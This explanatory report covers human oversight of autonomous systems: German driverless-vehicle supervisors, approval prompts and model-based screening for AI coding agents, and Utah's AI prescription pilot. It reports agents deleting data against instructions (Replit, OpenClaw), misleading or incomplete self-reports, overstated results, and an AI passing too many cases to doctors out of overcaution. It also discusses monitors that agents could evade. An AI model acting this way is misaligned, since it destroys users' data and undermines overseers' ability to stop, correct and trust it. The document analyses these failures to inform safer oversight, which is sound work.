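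The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must be able to drive within its approved area without permanent monitoring, and under the ordinance it is expected to need her only in exceptional situations. Each of her duties corresponds to something the vehicle must be able to do.

| The supervisor must | The vehicle must |
|---|---|
| Assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle signals, and release it if the data allow a judgement and it does not endanger traffic | Propose possible manoeuvres, send the data to judge them and signal in good time |
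| Deactivate the autonomous driving without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary | Signal in good time, and come to a safe stop by itself once deactivated |
| Assess signals about the vehicle's condition and take any measures that road safety requires | Report any loss of function at once |
| Contact the passengers without delay after a safe stop, and start any necessary safety measures | Stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights |

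The vehicle must also stop safely by itself when it reaches the limits of its ability or the edge of its operating area, when a fault impairs its driving, or when someone gains unauthorised access to its radio link. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and stop safely. Both the supervisor and passengers can deactivate the vehicle. The federal government's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gave this power only to the supervisor.

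The supervisor is not a remote driver, and Germany regulates remote driving in a separate ordinance of 2025. According to a draft published by the European Commission, the level 4 rules cannot cover remote driving because they assume that a system performs the driving task without a driver.

### A broken-down van

Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down van in a narrow street. To pass it, the shuttle would have to cross a solid white line, which traffic law forbids. Under section 1e of the Act, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must first stop safely. The shuttle therefore stops behind the van and switches on its hazard lights. It then proposes to cross the line, pass the van and return to its lane, and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge the manoeuvre.

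She has to contact the passengers without delay. Section 14 of the ordinance also requires her to investigate what triggered a safe stop and whether it was necessary, and to document the result, before she can end the stop. This need not take long when a van is in plain view.

She then assesses the proposed manoeuvre. If the van hides the oncoming lane, she cannot judge the manoeuvre from the data and has no duty to release it. She can wait or specify a different one, such as reversing to a side street. The federal government's bill would have required her to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data were sufficient to judge it. Read literally, this obliged her to release even a manoeuvre she judged to be dangerous. The Act instead requires her to assess the manoeuvre and makes safety a condition of its release.

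After the supervisor releases the manoeuvre, the shuttle must still check the current traffic itself and stay where it is if a cyclist appears. It passes the van only if both the supervisor and the vehicle accept the manoeuvre. If she never answers, the shuttle stays stopped and the passengers are delayed.

However, waiting can be dangerous if the shuttle has stopped just beyond a bend, because other drivers may run into it. When a safe stop endangers traffic, the ordinance requires that the vehicle be removed from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

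If a defect such as a failed sensor had caused the stop, a person would have to drive the shuttle manually until it was repaired. The ordinance allows manual driving by remote control only at walking pace and from within six metres. Driving any faster requires a driver's seat in the vehicle. A supervisor in a distant control room therefore needs a qualified colleague near the route.

### If the shuttle hits a cyclist

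Suppose the shuttle injures a cyclist while passing the van. The keeper is liable even without being at fault, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a technical defect does not normally qualify as force majeure. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For injuries caused by automated driving, the liability limit is €10 million, twice the usual amount.

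The supervisor is liable only if she intentionally or negligently breached her duties. German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but this presumption does not apply to the supervisor. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the product. A new EU directive expressly counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

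Who finally bears the cost depends on what the supervisor could see. If her screen showed the cyclist and she approved the manoeuvre anyway, she was probably negligent. The shuttle should not have carried it out either, so the manufacturer may also be liable. If the van hid the cyclist, a court would have to decide whether she should have realised that the picture was inadequate. If the cyclist appeared only after she had approved the manoeuvre on a clear road, only the shuttle could have prevented the collision.

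The cyclist receives compensation in all these cases, but the keeper's insurer may struggle to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because insurers have limited access to system data and cannot prove a specific breach of duty.

The Act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the weather, the delay and bandwidth of the connection, the times when the supervisor approved manoeuvres, and any commands sent from outside the vehicle. The vehicle records this data when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near misses, when it unexpectedly changes lanes or swerves, and when its operation is disrupted. Anyone who needs the data to pursue a claim after an accident can demand it from the keeper.

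But under the ordinance, this list is exhaustive, and it does not include the images and proposals that the vehicle sent to the supervisor. The required record would show when she released the manoeuvre, but not whether her screen showed the cyclist. It also includes releases but not refusals, so an authority could not use it to find out how often a supervisor turns down proposals. This would make it hard to distinguish a supervisor who approved everything from one who received only good proposals.

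### Seconds to judge

In the shuttle's case, the vehicle's own legal duties largely answer the objection that the law holds one person responsible for a decision she had only seconds to make, about a scene she had not been watching. The shuttle stops before it requests her approval, so she does not have to decide quickly to avert a danger. She has no duty to approve a manoeuvre she cannot judge, and the shuttle checks the manoeuvre again before it moves.

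The objection applies better to the driver of a level 3 car. Under the Act, that driver may look away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, typically with a few seconds' warning. The car is still moving, and the law presumes that the driver is at fault in an accident.

The answer is weaker where the Act lets a vehicle rely more on its supervisor. If some other impairment keeps the vehicle from handling the driving alone, it only has to be able to prompt her, with "sufficient time" to spare, to specify a manoeuvre. The Act gives no figure for this time and does not require the vehicle to stop first. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels about 167 metres in the 20 seconds that a supervisor might need to understand the scene. However, the exception relaxes only the first four technical requirements, so the vehicle must still stop safely by itself when it reaches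 its limits.

A supervisor may also feel rushed when a shuttle is stationary, because passengers complain, drivers behind it sound their horns and other vehicles send requests. Neither the Act nor the ordinance limits how many vehicles one person may supervise. The German word for "without delay", *unverzüglich*, means without culpable delay, so a supervisor who was busy with another emergency has not necessarily broken the law. Responsibility then shifts towards the keeper, who must ensure that the supervisor's tasks get done.

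The duty to investigate every safe stop would add to supervisors' workload during a mass stoppage. If supervisors had spent three minutes investigating each of the 1,593 longer stops during San Francisco's power cut, the investigations alone would have taken about 80 hours of work.

The vehicle also cannot catch every wrong answer. It must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, but it can do so only if it detects the danger. In Austin, a Waymo car accepted an agent's mistaken answer about a school bus, and a German vehicle that misread a scene in the same way could do the same.

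### Engineers and inspections

The ordinance requires the supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for the vehicle's class and pass a reliability check. More than three penalty points for traffic offences disqualify her.

With the keeper's consent, the supervisor can use assistants who have at least three years' professional experience with transport or motor vehicles. They don't need an engineering degree, but anyone who releases manoeuvres must have the right driving licence. The assistants train with the manufacturer at least once a year and finish with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Bainbridge recommended this kind of rehearsal for people who rarely have to step in, but the ordinance does not expressly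 require the supervisor herself to repeat it.

An engineering qualification helps a supervisor interpret a fault message, but deciding whether it is safe to pass a van depends more on experience of traffic. Companies consider the qualifications required of supervisors and maintenance staff too demanding, according to a 2024 Fraunhofer study summarised by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The rule for assistants partly addresses this complaint, since one engineer can work with several people who have practical experience.

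The keeper must also arrange three kinds of inspection:

| Interval | Inspection |
|---|---|
| Every day, before service starts | A test drive, then checks of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety systems |
| Every 90 days | A full inspection according to the manufacturer's manual |
| Every six months | The official roadworthiness test |

The fixed 90-day interval applies equally to a shuttle that covers 20 kilometres a day and a robotaxi that covers 300. An interval based on both distance and time would match wear better, although software and sensors can also develop faults in a vehicle that hardly moves.

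### No regular service by spring 2026

Before a vehicle can enter service, it needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) or an EU type approval. The keeper then defines an operating area, which the responsible authority must approve. The authority checks that the vehicle can handle the roads there and that it will not add significantly to the usual risks of traffic.

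The authority disregards unforeseeable circumstances, such as force majeure, when it judges whether an area is suitable. It might therefore ignore the risk of a citywide power cut, although the one in San Francisco badly overloaded remote staff. But the keeper must also prove that the supervisor can release manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle at all times. If this is no longer certain, the authority must revoke the approval, and the revocation takes effect even while the keeper contests it.

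The KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026. Under the ordinance, an area can get approval only for a vehicle that already has a permit, so presumably no area had been approved for regular service either. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing level 3 or level 4 functions, and about 15 trials of driverless buses and shuttles were under way. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen planned to launch level 4 robotaxis for business customers in 2026.

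The trials provide little evidence of how well the supervisor's role works. The ordinance requires permanent monitoring of test vehicles by a technical supervisor on site, whereas in regular service the supervisor may be far away and looking at something else. Section 1l of the Act provides for an official evaluation, but without regular service an evaluator cannot measure how often supervisors release manoeuvres, how long they take to do so or how often they are wrong.

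The studies and companies that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reviewed attribute the lack of permits mainly to the shortage of internationally harmonised rules, so it does not show that the supervisor's duties are too heavy. An EU type approval for level 4 vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500 a year, and companies fear that procedures will differ between the German states. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from a digital industry association, calls for a single national body, such as the KBA, to approve operating areas. The research service warns that the studies draw on industry opinion, so their agreement with the companies is not independent evidence.

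### What other laws ask of people

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main responsibility on organisations. One company is responsible for how an authorised car drives, and on journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act does not count a car as travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a design that relies on constant monitoring does not qualify. In cars that need someone in charge on board, that person must take over on request but is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove itself. The government has said it will bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

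California also regulates the company more than the individual. Its 2018 rules required a link that let a remote operator monitor a driverless car's status and talk to its passengers. They also required a training programme for remote operators, but not an engineering degree. A newer state rule sets a 30-second deadline for answering calls from first responders, while the German rules set no such deadline.

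Federal proposals in the United States have focused on the vehicle. The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senator Markey introduced in 2025, would make manufacturers define a vehicle's operating domain and keep the vehicle inside it. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Both bills place their main duties on manufacturers, although Markey's inquiry found large differences in what companies allow remote staff to do.

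Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, including AI that helps to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers of these high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist the tendency to rely on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules. Future versions of those rules must take Article 14's requirements into account.

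Article 14 gives the human the final decision, whereas German law requires a driverless vehicle to refuse a dangerous instruction from its supervisor. The German rule works because a vehicle can usually stop while people resolve a disagreement. A system that assesses loan applications has no equivalent safe stop, because delaying or refusing a loan can also harm the applicant.

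## AI software agents that ask for approval

An AI software agent can usually pause for an answer without hurting anyone, much as a German shuttle can wait behind a broken-down van. But an agent with access to a company's computers can do lasting damage by deleting files, publishing private data or shutting down other people's work. Many agents therefore ask their users to approve such actions. A user who approves them without looking may remove the last protection against a mistake, whereas not answering only delays the work.

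### What the approver decides

Feng and colleagues illustrate the approver's role with an agent reporting on generative AI's effect on the American economy. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays a plan but does not ask for comments on it. It chooses sources and datasets by itself, and asks the user when it needs a password or an access key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. At the end, it proposes a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it. An agent one level lower might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

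If the user does not supply a password the agent needs, only the agent's progress is affected. When the agent asks to take a consequential action, such as making a payment, safety depends on the user not wrongly approving it, and a missing reply is safe as long as the agent waits. Some products handle a missing reply differently depending on the question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex, the company's coding agent, and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, it makes assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions.

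An agent that asks for approval has to recognise which decisions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent that mistakes a consequential action for a minor one won't ask about it. Approval also adds safety only if the user would sometimes refuse. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

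### A coding task at the waterworks

Suppose a programmer at the waterworks asks a coding agent to correct the morning status report, which counts some filter rinses twice. The agent's permission rules resemble those that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes for the company's coding tool, except that a person decides the doubtful cases.

The agent may read and search files without asking, because this changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project, where the programmer can undo any edit with version control. He has added a rule that lets it run the project's tests. Almost everything else needs his approval.

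The agent finds the error, corrects it and runs the tests. It then asks to delete old build files and rebuild the program, and the prompt shows a standard command, "make clean && make". The user has approved this command many times, so he approves it again. But years ago a colleague stored the sensor calibration tables among the build files, and the command deletes them.

The agent reports in its summary that it has fixed the double counting and rebuilt the program, and that all tests passed. This is true, but the summary does not mention the tables. The programmer notices them in the list of deleted files and restores them from version control in a few minutes.

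Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same command in *Shall We Approve?* to explain why the text of a request can be a poor basis for approval. In one of their two example projects, the command deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in the other it deletes the source code and the version history as well. The outcome depends on a project file that the prompt does not show. Without the version history, the waterworks programmer would have needed a copy stored somewhere else.

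Caper lets the approver see what a command does before its effects become permanent. It takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records the effects. A separate AI model compares these with what the user asked for. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

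In a test with 682 tasks, the agent caused harm in 6.7% under Caper and in at least 14.8% under each of six existing systems. In a second test, where harmless-looking commands ran tools that damaged files, it caused harm in 7.8% of tasks under Caper and in at least 35.3% under the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Each system attempted each task only once, and a model, rather than a person, gave the approvals. A person might also decide better with a list of effects, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

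### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and rates their autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale.

| Kind of agent | Number | Typical level | When a person approves actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Some ask before editing files or running commands |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Usually only for high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying |
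| Business workflow platforms | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 in use | The business may be able to choose, as with HubSpot's Breeze |

The levels are ranges because one product can work in several ways. ChatGPT Agent, for example, operates between levels 2 and 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such a product may not anticipate which requests will lead to real-world actions. On business platforms, people are closely involved while they design an agent, but an incoming email or a database change may then start it with nobody watching.

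The documentation for 20 of the 30 agents describes a way to pause or stop them. The researchers found no documented way to stop four agents that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a company stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A company might hesitate to stop a faulty invoicing agent if that meant stopping its customer service agent too.

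The Index is based on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and the researchers did not test how the agents behaved. It may therefore omit stop buttons that were never documented and list some that do not work well.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked them to approve every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions and opened Gmail without asking. In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. A technical log recorded that the action had not required approval. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session.

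The companies may have changed these products since, but the walkthrough shows that a setting called "Needs approval" does not guarantee that a person approves anything. Users can also misunderstand when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a study by Shome and colleagues cited in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026).

### How people supervise coding agents

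Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval in late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

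The figures fit this interpretation but do not show that the interruptions prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption would come too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

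Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists its most common reasons for stopping.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
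| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

Only the last two reasons, which make up 23% of stops, clearly belong to the approver's role. Offering choices and clarifying requests account for 48% and are closer to level 3, where the user is a consultant. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and the study cannot show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

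Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, though some of these may have been simulations.

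Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by summer 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier account.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone cannot prove it, because it can be the same whether users catch a dangerous request or miss it. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and one is dangerous, a user who approves 97% rejects 30. The user prevents all the harm if the dangerous request is among those 30, and none of it otherwise.

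To find out, someone has to plant a dangerous request and record the answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. A model that screens commands in Claude Code judged the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

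| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model blocked 89%. The testers did worse as they saw more prompts, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more. This resembles complacency, since nearly all the earlier prompts had been harmless. Having a person review everything the model allowed would have added little, raising the total blocked to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

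Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agents work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their employer's database. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers rejected. A person who rejected everything would have scored 100%, so a complete test needs harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

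Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

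In the same figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. A plan describes the whole task, while each permission request covers one small step and there can be dozens of them. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they have evidently considered it. A developer could therefore ask for approval less often and have each request cover more of the task.

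### Models that screen actions

Several companies now use a model to answer most permission requests. Claude Code has done this by default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the practice to most of its Claude apps.

The screening model in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the model to allow something it should block. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may include instructions planted by an attacker. The drawback is that the model sometimes cannot tell where the agent got a piece of information, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

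The screening Anthropic first described had two stages. A quick first check, set to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reconsidered the flagged actions, which reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Alarm designers face the same trade-off when they set a threshold. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so the true miss rate after both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

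In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

OpenAI's version for Codex relies first on a sandbox, where the agent can work but cannot reach other files or the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. A reviewing model approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 actions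 would have interrupted somebody.

This reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. Yet it denied 90.3% of the cases in a test of actions that go too far in pursuit of the user's goal. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all requests and still catch most of the actions it should deny.

| Product | What the screening model considers | How often it blocks | When a person decides |
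|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user's messages and the proposed actions | 0.4% of ordinary actions in an early test | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks |
| Codex | The user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects | About 1% of reviewed actions | When the agent finds no safer way |
| Cursor | The action and the user's request; it can also open files | About 4% of reviewed actions | In about 7% of chats, at least once |

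*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the figures for Cursor, another coding tool. The rates cannot be used to rank the companies because each company sends a different selection of actions to its reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. It never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent hiding its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request. They want other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

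Feng and colleagues allow the approver to be an AI, so an agent with automatic screening can still count as level 4. But the user's role is then closer to level 5, where the user only observes. Safety depends mainly on the sandbox, the screening model and the rules people wrote beforehand. The few questions that still reach the user are likely to be difficult, and they may concern work the user has not followed for hours.

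### Summaries written by the agent

A user who no longer approves each action relies more on the agent's account of its work. The agent writes this status report about itself and may leave out what the user most needs to know. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

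An agent can also exaggerate its success. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and that their write-ups overstated the results. A manager who read only the write-ups might have paid for more of the same work.

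Adding agents does not necessarily provide a check. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that safe behaviour in a single model did not automatically carry over to a team of copies of that model. One apparent reason was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves problems to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, as did giving the team a shared document of safety requirements, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

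Users can rely less on the agent's own account of its actions if another program records them. The waterworks programmer found the missing tables in version control's list of deleted files. Caper's reports also cover attempts to use the network and access to sensitive files. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a script meant to check a project's software dependencies read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers. The script changed no files, so a list of changes would have been empty.

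A complete record is too long for most people to read. Caper reduced the raw log for that script from 165 kilobytes to a 3.4-kilobyte report. The agent under review should not choose what goes into the short version, because it could leave out the same things it left out of its own summary. Of the 30 agents in the Index, ten provide detailed records of their actions and six show only summarised reasoning.

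### Deleted data and ignored instructions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent had misunderstood a vague request, and nothing required it to ask before making a deletion that affected other people.

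In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported a more serious loss while building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze, but it deleted the app's live database. It then wrote that rolling the database back could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

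In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described connecting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She had told it to suggest messages for deletion but wait for her confirmation. It started deleting messages without her confirmation. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was working on and stopped it there. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

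Lemkin and Yue had each set a clear limit, but only in conversation with the agent. The agent could still delete the data, and no other software checked whether it had permission.

### What a working stop needs

A stop command typed into the chat works only if the agent reads, interprets and follows it. A reliable stop works from outside the agent, by ending its program or withdrawing its access to the data. Reliable approval also depends on limits enforced from outside the agent. In Codex, for example, the sandbox limits what the agent may reach, and OpenAI notes that replacing the human reviewer with a model does not widen those limits.

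Ending an agent's program may not stop work it has already passed to other machines. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training runs on hundreds of processors. The screening model flagged the commands before they ran. Otherwise, stopping the agent would have required ending its program, cancelling the queued deletions and stopping any other agents it had started.

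Stopping can also leave work half done. If an agent is moving customer records from one table to another and stops in the middle, some records may be in both tables and others in neither. Database engineers avoid this with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all. Caper treats each command as a transaction, although it can undo only changes made inside its own workspace.

Stopping an agent takes time, even with a good stop control. If an agent deletes 200 emails a minute, and its user needs one minute to notice and two to reach the right control, 600 emails will be deleted before it stops. A faster stop would save some of them, but a mailbox that keeps deleted messages for 30 days would let the user recover them all. The agent must not have permission to empty that store or delete backups. A version history kept in the same folder as the code does not protect against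 a command that deletes the folder. People should also practise restoring the data, so that they don't have to rely on an agent to tell them whether it is possible.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read or exposing private data that a stranger has copied. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) places any agent whose actions are irreversible in its highest risk tier, even if the agent's autonomy is low. A person's approval is most valuable for irreversible actions. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, asking for approval only for those would send its user about four requests a day, few enough to read each one properly.

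## Reviewing AI decisions afterwards in Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began testing whether an AI system from a company called Doctronic can renew prescriptions while doctors check its decisions afterwards. By then, a patient may already have taken the medicine, which is hard to undo. State officials describe the test as the first state-approved programme to give an AI system a legal role in decisions about renewals, according to Medical Economics (2026). Under the plan, doctors approve the first renewals before they reach a pharmacy, review later ones afterwards, and eventually review only a sample.

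### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Utah can temporarily waive some of its rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It lists 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

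A patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, first proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The AI reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks questions in eight areas. It confirms the drug and dose, the condition being treated and whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and blood tests, and checks her other medicines for interactions.

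The AI must pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case falls outside medical guidelines or if the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
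| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Other accounts differ from the agreement on the number of reviews. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 advance reviews for each group of medicines, while the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that 10% of cases will be checked in phase two, while the agreement requires all of them to be checked.

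### Results by late 2026

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it started, and there is no public sign that it had left that phase by early December. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months.

| What the AI did | Share of cases | What the doctors thought |
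|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91%; the first or a second doctor agreed in 97% |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 28% | They agreed in 69% and found the AI overcautious in 31% |

The 97% figure overstates how often doctors agreed with the AI. Out of every 100 renewals it recommended, the first doctor accepted 91 and wanted more information about nine. A second doctor reviewed only those nine and agreed with the AI on about six, so the second review could only raise the score. If the second doctor had reviewed all 100 and independently queried 9% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83.

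The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained more recent data, which the radio station KUER published in October. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% in the May figures. Perhaps the May figures left out many patients who gave up or failed an early check before the AI reached a recommendation.

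Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted no reports of serious safety incidents. These statements are weak evidence of safety because few patients had used the service and the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of. A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company that renewed her blood thinner. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

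The state has changed the pilot without suspending it. In April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that it refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. In May, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter limits. By the time of the slides, the state had removed one drug and clarified the process for certain others. The removed drug was presumably flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the memorandum singled out.

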